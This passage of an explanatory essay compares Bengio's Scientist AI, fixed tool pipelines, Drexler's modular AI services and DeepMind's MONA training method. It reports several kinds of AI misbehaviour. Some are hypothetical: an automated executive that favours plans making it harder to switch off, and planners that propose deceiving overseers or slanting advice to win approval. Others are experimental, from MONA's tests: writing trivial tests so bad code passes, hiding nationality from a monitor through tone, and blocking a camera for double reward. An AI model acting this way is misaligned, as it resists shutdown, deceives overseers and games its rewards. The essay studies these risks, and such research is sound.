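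A critical essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that a system that does not act will be a poor scientist, because the best research involves actively seeking information and observation alone often cannot reveal causes. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. A commenter replied that a model can rely on background assumptions, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes.

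The training data would also include the results of experiments people have already run. For new questions, the 2025 proposal is to use the system's predictions to design experiments, without training an agent by reinforcement learning. This answers much of the objection in principle, but if people have to approve and run each experiment, progress may be slower than in a laboratory where an AI agent can explore freely. According to the essay, such laboratories are likely to stay ahead.

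### Predicting agents without reproducing them

To predict what a fraudster will do next, a system has to represent the fraudster's plans. The essay's author worries that training on human text will bring back the malicious characters that language models can play. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor learns to explain such characters, much as a detective can reconstruct a crime without wanting to commit it. If the evidence suggested a hidden agent was manipulating events, an honest predictor's estimates of harm would rise, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

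This reply works for agents that the Predictor describes in its theories. A planner that formed inside the network and shaped its answers would be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to expose many such planners, because the reasons it states have to contribute to accurate predictions. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The safety case only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows, which researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio settles for a weaker property, that the system may withhold knowledge but will not confidently assert something false. This property holds only in the limit of enough data and computation.

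People could also rebuild an imitator or an agent from an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that a good Predictor would retain the information a language model needs to predict the next word. Someone could therefore ask it how a given person would continue a text, and repeat the question for each new word. Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor can be turned into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He sees this as a route to safe agents and believes that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for them, but the published safety case does not include guarantees for agents.

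### Whether it could arrive in time

Scientist AI would have to compete with rapidly improving systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and had not yet decided on its final product.

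Bengio answers that Scientist AI can reuse most of the data and methods behind current models, and that it can be useful early on as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He also thinks the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is sure to work. Wiblin asked why the leading companies had not adopted the design if it might also be more capable. Bengio said that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

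The safety case requires developers to train the Predictor from scratch. Adapting an existing language model would cost less and could still test the idea, but the model might already have acquired the goals that the design is meant to prevent, so the guarantee would not apply. A Predictor used as a guardrail must also be able to assess the actions it checks. If it is much weaker than the agent it monitors, it may miss harmful actions, or be so uncertain that it blocks useful ones.

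LawZero had reported no trained Scientist AI by November 2026. Its *Research* page listed theoretical work and one experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could detect which sentence had been targeted. The result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components.

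The software that sorts facts from claims is also unfinished. The safety case sets out what it must do but gives no working algorithm. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a future Predictor by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and by checking whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests could show whether the system distinguishes what is true from what people say. Researchers would have to train many predictors and search them for hidden goals to find out whether dangerous ones are as rare as the theorem requires.

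## Fixed tool pipelines compared with agents that plan their own steps

Companies that want to use a language model without letting it plan the job can build a fixed workflow, which is simpler than waiting for Bengio's Predictor. People decide in advance which model and tool calls a fixed workflow makes, and in what order. In an agent loop, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If a fixed workflow does a job as well as an agent loop, the job does not require a system that plans its own steps.

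### Two ways to fix a bug

Sqlfluff is a program that checks the style of database queries. One of its rules recommends the function COALESCE over two alternatives, IFNULL and NVL, and the warning ought to name whichever of the two it has found. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, use this example in describing their fixed workflow for repairing software, which goes through the same stages for every bug:

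1. Software lists the project's files, and the model picks the three that look most likely to need changes. A separate text search adds others.
2. The model sees only the names of the functions and classes in those files and picks the relevant ones. It then reads their code and marks places to edit, and it repeats this last step to get four sets of places.
3. For each set, the model writes ten possible repairs, or 40 in all.
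4. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Software runs them on the unrepaired program, drops those that fail to show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
5. Software runs the project's existing tests on every repair and keeps the repairs that break the least. Of these, it prefers any that pass the new test, and it submits the repair that occurs most often.

The model makes many judgements but never decides what to do next. If every repair fails the new test, the workflow ignores that test. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless cannot go back and revise its diagnosis at this stage.

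SWE-agent, from Princeton University, is an agent loop for the same job. At each turn, the model writes a short thought and a command, such as a search or an edit. Software runs the command and shows the model the result. For the sqlfluff bug, the model might search for the rule's number, open the file, change the warning and run the tests. If a test still expects the old wording, the model can read that test and decide whether to change it. The model stops when it judges that the bug is fixed, which can take 30 or 40 turns.

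*PatchPilot* calls the first approach human-based planning and the second agent-based planning.

### How a fixed pipeline caught up with the agents of 2024

Xia and colleagues tested Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source Python projects. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 96 of them (32%), more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. Two open-source agents using the same model, AutoCodeRover-v2 and Moatless, solved 30.7% and 24.7%. Some commercial agents did better. MentatBot, which also used GPT-4o, solved 38%, and the best solved 43%. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

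Xia and colleagues attributed the agents' results to the limits of the models then available, which misused tools, struggled to choose among the many possible actions and let one wrong step mislead all the later ones. Better models could overcome these weaknesses, but the pipeline would still be rigid, and this rigidity already caused problems. Agentless produced tests that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 problems, but only 94 of these tests showed the bug as fixed when run on the correct repair.

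Agents have since overtaken pipelines of this kind. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) grouped all entries published up to July 2025 by how much of the order of steps people had set. The table shows results for four of these groups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems.

| Design | Entries | Median solved | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow without agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
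| Fixed workflow with one agent inside it | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed workflow with several agents inside it | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| One agent that sets its own steps | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |

The difference in medians overstates the gap, because the first group includes the benchmark's earliest baselines, some of which used models as old as GPT-3.5 and solved almost nothing. But even the best pipeline without agents scored more than 20 percentage points below the best agent. Martinez and Franch suggest that newer models reason well enough to need less guidance from a workflow.

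In the top entry, people set the order of the stages and agents choose the steps within them. A system described as a fixed workflow may therefore still have parts that plan.

More recent scores are of little use for comparing pipelines with agents. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Software Engineering* that OpenAI warned that SWE-bench Verified problems were increasingly likely to be in models' training data and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), SWE-bench Pro uses SWE-agent's loop, so its scores mostly show how models compare within that loop, not how loops compare with pipelines.

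Results on small benchmarks also depend heavily on chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared agents on 48 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The best run cost $170.78. A run costing $34.16 solved seven fewer problems, but with so few problems in the test, the difference was not statistically significant. The paper still cites Agentless as evidence that a fixed pipeline can compete, but that evidence dates from 2024.

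### From pipeline training to an agent

Fixed workflows have also been useful for training. Each stage is a single question with an answer that software can check, so developers can reward a model for answering correctly. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps before a test shows whether its repair works, and it is then hard to tell which steps led to the result.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fill two roles in a pipeline, repairing bugs and writing tests. The model produced 40 repairs and 40 tests for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Software scored each repair by adding the share of failing tests it fixed to the share of passing tests it did not break, then submitted the highest-scoring repair. The pipeline solved 60.4% of the problems, a record for workflows without agents.

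The researchers then trained the model on 5,000 recorded agent runs and ran it in SWE-agent's loop, where it solved 48.6% of problems with one attempt at each. The pipeline's advantage came from generating many candidates. When limited to one repair and one test per problem, the pipeline solved 48.0%, about the same as the agent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that pipeline training gives a model skills, such as finding faults and checking its own work, that carry over to an agent. Pipeline training may not be the only cause, because the model's earlier training included some artificial examples of agents at work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a later model whose developers also used a simplified version of Agentless, to focus training on writing repairs.

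A fixed workflow restricts what a system does, but the model inside it may already have most of the skills an agent needs. A developer can therefore use modest extra training to turn a model prepared largely for a fixed workflow into an agent.

### Nineteen tasks with the same model and tools

Leaderboard entries differ in their models, tools and amounts of effort. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) held the model and tools constant. They ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks in finance, medicine, scheduling, tax and other fields. Over about six weeks, they wrote and tuned a fixed workflow for each task by hand. They also gave an agent loop the same tools and let it choose the order in which to use them. Some tools were ordinary code, and others were separate calls to the model, each given only the information needed for one part of the task.

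The table gives accuracy and the cost of 100 examples for some of the tasks.

| Task | Workflow accuracy | Agent accuracy | Workflow cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Work with hospital records | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Airline baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | $0.97 | $2.40 |
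| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions on a small table about penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the agent on 7, and the workflow was cheaper on all 19. The agent never led by more than 0.09, while the workflow led by 0.43 on FinQA and 0.35 on income tax. Some of the narrow results mean little, such as the agent's lead in customer service, which was two conversations out of 54.

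The agent struggled partly because it often made errors in writing its tool calls, which caused them to fail. It also had to plan a sequence of steps for every example, though questions about financial reports mostly need the same few steps.

Kumar and colleagues also tried an intermediate design, in which the model wrote a complete plan for each example before using any tool. This design averaged only 0.49, so a model that planned its own steps generally did better if it could see results and adjust.

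Some tasks needed neither a fixed pipeline nor an agent. A single carefully written prompt, with no tools, scored 0.98 on the penguin questions. Across all 19 tasks such prompts averaged 0.56, the same as the agent, though they failed completely on the hospital records, which require real tools. Much of the benefit of careful wording came from instructions that listed steps to follow, so a person had again done part of the planning. Without those instructions, the average fell to 0.50.

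The comparison favours workflows because people spent weeks tuning them, while the agent worked from a default prompt, and because people designed the tools with the workflows in mind. On eight of the tasks, the researchers replaced these tools with new ones based on records of earlier runs, and the agent's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost level with the workflows' 0.55. With the new tools, the agent cost $11.17 per 100 examples, compared with $0.49 for the workflows, mainly because of one expensive task about basketball contracts.

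The choice of model may matter even more. DeepSeek-V3.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with tools. The difference could be large, judging by the software leaderboards, where agents went from trailing Agentless to leading it within about a year. The workflows' lower cost is likely to last longer than their higher accuracy, because an agent uses computation to decide what to do.

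### A script and an agent in a breast clinic

When a procedure hardly varies, ordinary code may be enough. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated the downloading of mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which a doctor in Brazil had been doing by hand. They built both a conventional script, with no language model, and an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite to control a web browser. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

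| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which files to download | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script made 5 mistakes in 456 decisions and the agent made 16. The agent was also less consistent. It missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients were the same.

This was close to an ideal case for a script. The study covered one website, whose layout did not change, and the agent used a small, cheap model. Agents are supposed to cope better with new layouts, but Schulz and colleagues could not test this. Their results show that this job did not require a planner and that using one made it slower and more expensive.

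### What companies run

Many companies that say they use agents run something close to a fixed workflow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who had built 86 working or pilot systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows that people had laid out in advance. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams accepted less capable systems in exchange for control and named reliability as their biggest difficulty.

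Of the teams that had compared their system with ordinary software or human labour, 83% preferred what they called an agent. The reported number of companies using agents can therefore be much higher than the number that let a model plan a long job.

These figures are limited because Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and collected the data between April and November 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. But a smaller study from May 2026, *Agentic AI in Industry*, found a similar pattern. It sorted companies by the most autonomous AI system each used regularly. Seven had got no further than assistants that help people write and explain code, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran pipelines with several agents. None regularly used systems at the study's two highest levels of autonomy. The most important factor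 was whether a company could put firm enough limits on what a system could see and produce, since capable agents were already available.

Other evidence suggests that AI systems are being given more freedom. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 tools that let language models work with other software. Between January 2025 and February 2026, tools that can change something, rather than just look at it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for open-ended settings, where a system's possible actions are hard to list in advance, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads don't show whether a model plans its own steps, because a fixed workflow can call the same tools.

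Coding is the clearest case of agents working at scale. Hassan and colleagues cite a collection of 932,791 proposed code changes that agents had written by August 2025. Code is unusually easy to check because a project's tests catch many errors before they do harm. In other fields, companies may keep fixed workflows even where an agent would be more capable, partly because they have no comparable way to catch errors.

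### Planning before the work begins

Fixed workflows often succeed because their designers have already done the planning. Before Schulz and colleagues could write their script, they had to learn that the titles on the laboratory's website were unreliable, that letters about upcoming operations had names similar to the reports, and that a side panel displayed the text of each report. They then wrote four ways to obtain a file and put them in order, so the script could try the next one whenever one failed, without any model of why the plan worked.

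A fixed tool pipeline carries out a plan it did not make, so it lacks part of what Carlsmith means by agentic planning. It resembles the factory robot that welds from a stored list.

A fixed pipeline suits jobs whose steps are known in advance and that recur often enough to justify the design work. At the clinic, the script saved about 16 cents a report. If it had cost $5,000 more to develop than the agent, the clinic would have needed about 32,000 reports to recover the difference. Writing a workflow for a one-time job may take longer than doing the job.

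Developers also have to redo the planning when circumstances change. Hassan and colleagues note that developers must rewrite a workflow's logic by hand but can redirect an autonomous agent in ordinary language. Even when the website had not changed, the clinic's script sometimes saved the wrong part of a page until engineers found the cause in its records.

An AI system can also design the workflows. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write workflows, study their failures and revise them. With the hand-made tools, its workflows averaged 0.69 on the eight tasks, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. On the task of planning trips between cities, Gemini raised the score from 0.21 to 1.00 by writing an ordinary program that searched for valid routes without calling a language model. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the version that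 did best on the same questions they used for scoring.

In this arrangement, the system in daily use need not plan, but the process that designs it does, by testing options and revising them when they fail. This still has advantages, since the planner runs for a limited time and people can read the finished workflow before anyone relies on it. Reading it may be hard, though. Some of the programs ran to hundreds of steps and did not use the tools that the researchers had intended for them, and Kumar and colleagues leave how to audit them to later research.

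### A test for open-ended work

None of these studies shows that a fixed workflow can handle work whose steps nobody knows at the start. Soares's argument about long tasks implies that it would fail because its plan would need too many branches. This needs to be tested by experiment, since a few general stages might cover more cases than he expects.

To test this, designers could build a workflow for a broad kind of work, such as running a small online shop, and freeze it before they see the tasks. An agent would get the same strong model, tools and amount of preparation. The tasks would last days and include events the designers had not foreseen, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a payment website changing its layout. The researchers would record how often people had to step in to repair either system, and what those repairs cost.

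If the frozen workflow performed as well as the agent, that would be good evidence that a system can do such work without planning its own steps. If the workflow did so only because people kept rewriting it, people would still be supplying the plan, as they also may when they approve each step of a modular system. The researchers would also have to check that no stage repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, because that would make the workflow an agent loop.

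## Modular systems under human supervision

A company can also divide a job among several AI systems and have people make the decisions that connect their work. One system might forecast sales and another draft contracts, while a manager reads both results and decides what happens next. Unlike the designers of a fixed workflow, who plan everything beforehand, these people can keep planning during the work. No single system seems to need goals beyond its own task. Even so, the systems and people may plan collectively, and the people may contribute less than they appear to.

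### General intelligence as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI from such parts. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured superintelligence as a single agent that could do anything and kept improving itself. One of the services develops new services. When someone wants to automate a new task, it interprets the request, suggests designs, asks questions, and builds and tests a system. The collection can eventually cover almost any task, although no single service can do everything.

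Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Drexler argues that if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, all its computation will go into translating, because any other computation would be wasted. Shah (2019), in a summary of the report, compares this with designing vehicles. Engineers who optimise hard for speed get a racing car and those who optimise for carrying passengers get a bus, and neither group gets a generally capable vehicle.

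AI research consists of tasks, such as searching for better network designs and testing new systems, that researchers can automate one at a time. Once they have automated most of them, AI technology could improve very quickly without any system modifying itself. Drexler thinks people could leave much of the basic research on algorithms to machines. He would keep people heavily involved in building applications, which includes finding out what the client wants.

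Drexler treats agents as one kind of product that the services can supply. He argues only that agents with open-ended powers of self-improvement would add nothing of value. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Many agentic planners fall between the two, because they pursue a goal for a limited time and then stop.

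He also warns in his report that services are not inherently safe, because they could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. He calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

### Whether separate parts can compete

Shah expected services to arrive before general agents, because systems that engineers assemble from parts tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But he expected a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, networks that learned the whole task from input to output had overtaken systems built from hand-designed stages.

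In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a reason for this pattern. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He thought a learned system might well contain modules, but that people understood cognition too poorly to specify the best ones. Many services would also need the same mental abilities, so merging the services would be efficient. Ngo saw a dilemma for Drexler, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

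Language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised tasks, but by the time he revisited his report in 2023, a single model could translate, summarise and write code. He pointed out that general ability makes narrow roles easier to fill, since developers can adapt one model to many jobs with a little training or a suitable prompt. But he accepted that language models had weakened his argument that a broad agent would be too complex to build, and he now considered the development of general agents likely. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused ones.

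Results in software repair are still inconclusive. Agents overtook fixed pipelines within about a year, as Shah would have expected, but the top entry in mid-2025 ran several agents within stages that people had designed.

A modular system is less appealing if one model fills every role, because a reviewer made from the same model as the planner may share its blind spots. Drexler suggests giving the copies different training and instructions, having some propose solutions while others compete to find flaws, and giving the critics no memory of earlier exchanges. These measures make it harder for the copies to cooperate, but the critics will still miss any flaw that none of the copies can identify.

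### An automated chief executive

Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's strategic planning with four modules. A forecaster predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. A proposer generates plans that the forecaster rates highly. A checker predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and an assigner breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Engineers have connected the modules so that the whole system pursues the goal of making the company rich by lawful means, though no single module has that goal.

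The connections can be added one at a time to find where the planning begins.

| Connection | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| People enter plans into the forecaster | Comparing plans that people thought of |
| The forecaster ranks the proposer's plans | Searching for the plan that would earn most |
| The checker removes some plans | Searching within predicted legal and ethical limits |
| The assigner sends out the winning plan | Acting on the plan |
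| Results return to the forecaster and proposer | Changing the plan when it meets an obstacle |

Once the forecaster ranks the proposer's plans, the two modules together use a model of the world to choose plans by their predicted results, which neither module does alone. It is debatable whether they already count as an agentic planner, because Carlsmith requires a planner to carry out its plans but also counts some systems that only answer questions. If the assigner sends out the top-ranked plan without waiting for human approval, the system clearly counts.

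In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) set a stricter test. They say that a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. The automated executive meets the last condition only if it learns from results. Otherwise, it might keep opening shops after its customers had moved online. Miehling and colleagues also argue that a group of fairly simple agents can gain abilities that none has alone by interacting with one another, with people and with their surroundings. They support this with mechanisms from other sciences, not an experiment on a system like Carlsmith's. If they are right, a company could end up with a planner that nobody meant to build, unlike Carlsmith's executive, which its engineers intended to plan.

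The forecaster largely determines whether the whole system is strategically aware, because judging a chief executive's plans requires predicting the effects of having power. Suppose the proposer suggests a plan that would make it harder for the directors to switch the system off. If the forecaster predicts that the company will earn more under the system than under a human successor, it will rank this plan higher. In this case, an accurate forecast is enough to make the system favour keeping power, even though no module values power.

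The checker may reject such a plan, but in a wide search it is likely to miss some. For example, if the proposer generates 10,000 plans, 500 of them illegal, and the checker catches 99% of the illegal ones, five get through. If breaking the law helps achieve the goal, one of those five may well have the highest forecast of all the remaining plans.

Wei Dai, a critic of Drexler's report, raised a similar problem in the discussion under Shah's summary. Shah had described a plan-maker that spends an hour on a plan and an executor that carries out the next step of any plan it receives. He suggested that combining these two bounded services would not produce a system that seeks power as a means to its goals. Dai replied that if someone told the plan-maker to cure cancer, it could still write a plan within its time limit that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person could review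 the plan and reject it, but Dai thought somebody in a hurry might remove the human review. Shah agreed that he had been wrong, and said that the dangerous sub-goals would be in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He still thought this made them easier to find and fix, though he could not say exactly why.

A person's effect on the automated executive depends on which role they fill. Someone who replaces the proposer can think of perhaps a dozen plans a week, so the system considers fewer plans and rarely any strange ones. A human forecaster restricts the company to plans whose value a person can see. A human checker can reject plans, but the software still picks the winner from those that pass. A human assigner who just forwards tasks changes almost nothing. Carlsmith notes that if a person's work does not meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may make no difference whether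 a person or a machine does it.

### Dividing agency into four parts

In 2024, researchers who drew on Drexler's work proposed a more general division of agency into goals, situational awareness, planning and the capacity to act. To make tea, for example, someone has to want tea, know where the kettle is, decide to go downstairs and switch it on, and have the hands and legs to do so. Situational awareness here includes any knowledge of the world relevant to the goal, not only a system's knowledge about itself.

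Goals, knowledge, planning and action often come from different people. Someone who consults a coach brings the goal and describes the situation, and the coach contributes only planning. A doctor contributes both knowledge and planning by running tests and recommending treatment, while the patient wants to get well and takes the pills. A web designer can plan and build a site without knowing why the client wants it. The executor of a will does everything except choose the goal.

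Engineers can divide an AI system in the same way. Software can store a written goal, send it to a planning model with a description of the situation, and pass the resulting plan to other programs. People can test or replace each part separately. The planning model might not need goals of its own, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything.

But the parts depend on one another. Much of situational awareness is knowing which facts matter, and this changes with the plan. The kettle's location is irrelevant to someone who decides to boil water in a pan. A planner therefore has to keep requesting new information, and every exchange takes time and may lose information. The proposal acknowledges these drawbacks. It also accepts that a strong general planner without goals might be hard to build, and that any goals the planner had could distort its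 plans.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares language agents with animals. A brain links prediction, memory and action through dense connections that it constantly adjusts in response to what the body does. In a typical language agent, a model predicts text while separate software holds the memory, grants permissions, runs the tools and decides when to stop. The model and the software communicate only through text and other symbols. Engineers can therefore easily record what the agent does and restrict its tools, but the model doesn't receive any information that the software leaves out of these messages. Small changes in the messages' wording or format can also change how the agent behaves. An agent may even do poorly in tests because of a flaw in how the two parts communicate, and become much more capable after a minor fix.

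The comparison suggests that dividing a system has drawbacks, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* does not measure how large they are. Language agents already work in a partly divided form, so a system's parts need not be as tightly connected as a brain's. Ngo's objection would be hardest to answer for tasks like developing a new theory, where each step can change which facts matter. It would be easier to answer for a task such as booking travel, which needs only a few facts that are easy to write down.

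### When supervision supplies the foresight

A supervisor supplies foresight when their own expectations about the future determine what the system does. For example, a logistics system might propose closing a warehouse. A manager who knows the region may expect the closure to drive away a major customer and ask for a different plan. Another may see only that the proposal saves money and breaks no rule, and approve it. Both managers supervised the system, but in the second case all the foresight came from the software. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the company would have acted differently if the supervisor had expected different consequences.

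A supervisor can contribute foresight only if they see enough of the plan, understand why it is supposed to work, and can realistically reject it. A list of tasks for the coming week might not show what the tasks lead to. The system's stated reasons can help, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cautions that a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. Rejecting the plan may be unrealistic if other systems have already acted on half of it or if nobody has prepared an alternative.

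An AI adviser's recommendations depend on how developers score them. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised for its results if the client follows it from advice optimised for whatever results it brings about. Suppose one plan would earn $100 million, but the directors have only a 40% chance of adopting it. Another would earn $60 million, and a misleading presentation raises its chance of adoption to 90%. A system that scores plans as if the directors will adopt them recommends the $100 million plan. If the score includes the chance of adoption, the plans are worth $40 million and $54 million, so the system recommends the misleading one. Drexler warns that competition might favour appealing advice anyway, because clients may choose the adviser they find most persuasive.

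Human supervision becomes less thorough as a system makes more and faster decisions. A person who spends five minutes on each decision can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If the system needs 10,000 approvals in the same eight hours, the person has less than three seconds for each. A company can have the person check only a sample, or approve general plans instead of single actions, but the software then has to plan ahead for the actions that the person doesn't review.

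Drexler thinks people can cope with this by choosing where to take part. They could leave quick tactical choices to AI and keep the strategic ones, which are fewer and slower. AI services could also criticise plans and predict which actions people would disapprove of. Ngo doubts that this division will last. He argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The service that coordinates all the others would worry him most, because it would need broad knowledge, strong planning and long periods of work, all of which bounded services were supposed to avoid.

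Both views could be correct for different decisions. A person can contribute foresight to a few major choices as long as they understand the options. If AI advice becomes too sophisticated for people to understand, having fewer decisions to make will no longer help, because even a supervisor with plenty of time will judge plans by how good they appear.

### Training on single steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method that builds human foresight into training by combining "myopic optimisation" with "non-myopic approval". Its senior author, Shah, had doubted that modular services could compete.

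In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards over the whole task. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, its training at step i favours actions that increase

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. Under MONA, training favours actions that increase

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An action that sets up a trick for later therefore gains nothing from the trick's success. It pays off only if the overseer already considers it a good idea.

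MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through several steps that its developers would not have wanted, at least two of which work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues proved, for a simple causal diagram, that MONA gives the system no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

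In MONA, "myopic" describes how the system is trained. The system can still carry out a long task if the overseer's approval guides it through the steps, whereas the myopic agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues only had to reach a goal with their next action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad code could pass. With the same ratings, MONA produced lower scores on the model's own tests but better code, as measured by high-quality tests that the model never saw. This held across ten training runs.

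In the second setting, a model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it emphasised how little money she had left. The monitor had access to the full text but imposed almost no penalties. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

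This is a warning for anyone who relies on a supervisor to read everything a system writes. However, the monitor's penalties did little to cause the hiding. In one experiment, the model still hid nationality in its tone even when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, a simulated agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game after one box. The agent can earn twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box, which earns no immediate reward. The figures in the first two rows below come from Heath's (2026) analysis, in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, of data released by Farquhar and colleagues. The last row comes from Heath's own follow-up.

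| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With exact approval, the overseer knew how valuable each move was to an agent that behaved as intended. Real overseers don't know this, so Heath trained simple classifiers to estimate it. The agents trained this way never cheated, but they seldom completed the task and so had little chance to cheat. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It is unclear whether longer training would make these agents competent or teach them to block the camera.

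In a fourth setting, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent it. The agents explored such deals but never settled on one under either method, so the experiment did not test MONA's benefit.

None of these experiments used a human overseer. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the longer one took place on a 16-square grid. The experiments support the idea that an overseer can supply the foresight used in training, but they do not yet support the claim that people could supply enough of it for a task that lasts weeks.

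### What the overseer may look at

MONA works only if the overseer judges each step by its expected results rather than its observed ones. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, instead of having a model rate it, and rewarded the first model according to whether the resulting decision was correct. The cheating then returned, with the first model learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use the applicant's nationality.

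An overseer who asks a powerful forecaster for help can run into the same trouble. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, so the overseer approves the step without realising why it works. Carlsmith's automated executive would have this problem if its directors approved whatever the earnings forecaster recommended. The directors would supply the foresight only if they understood why a plan should raise earnings.

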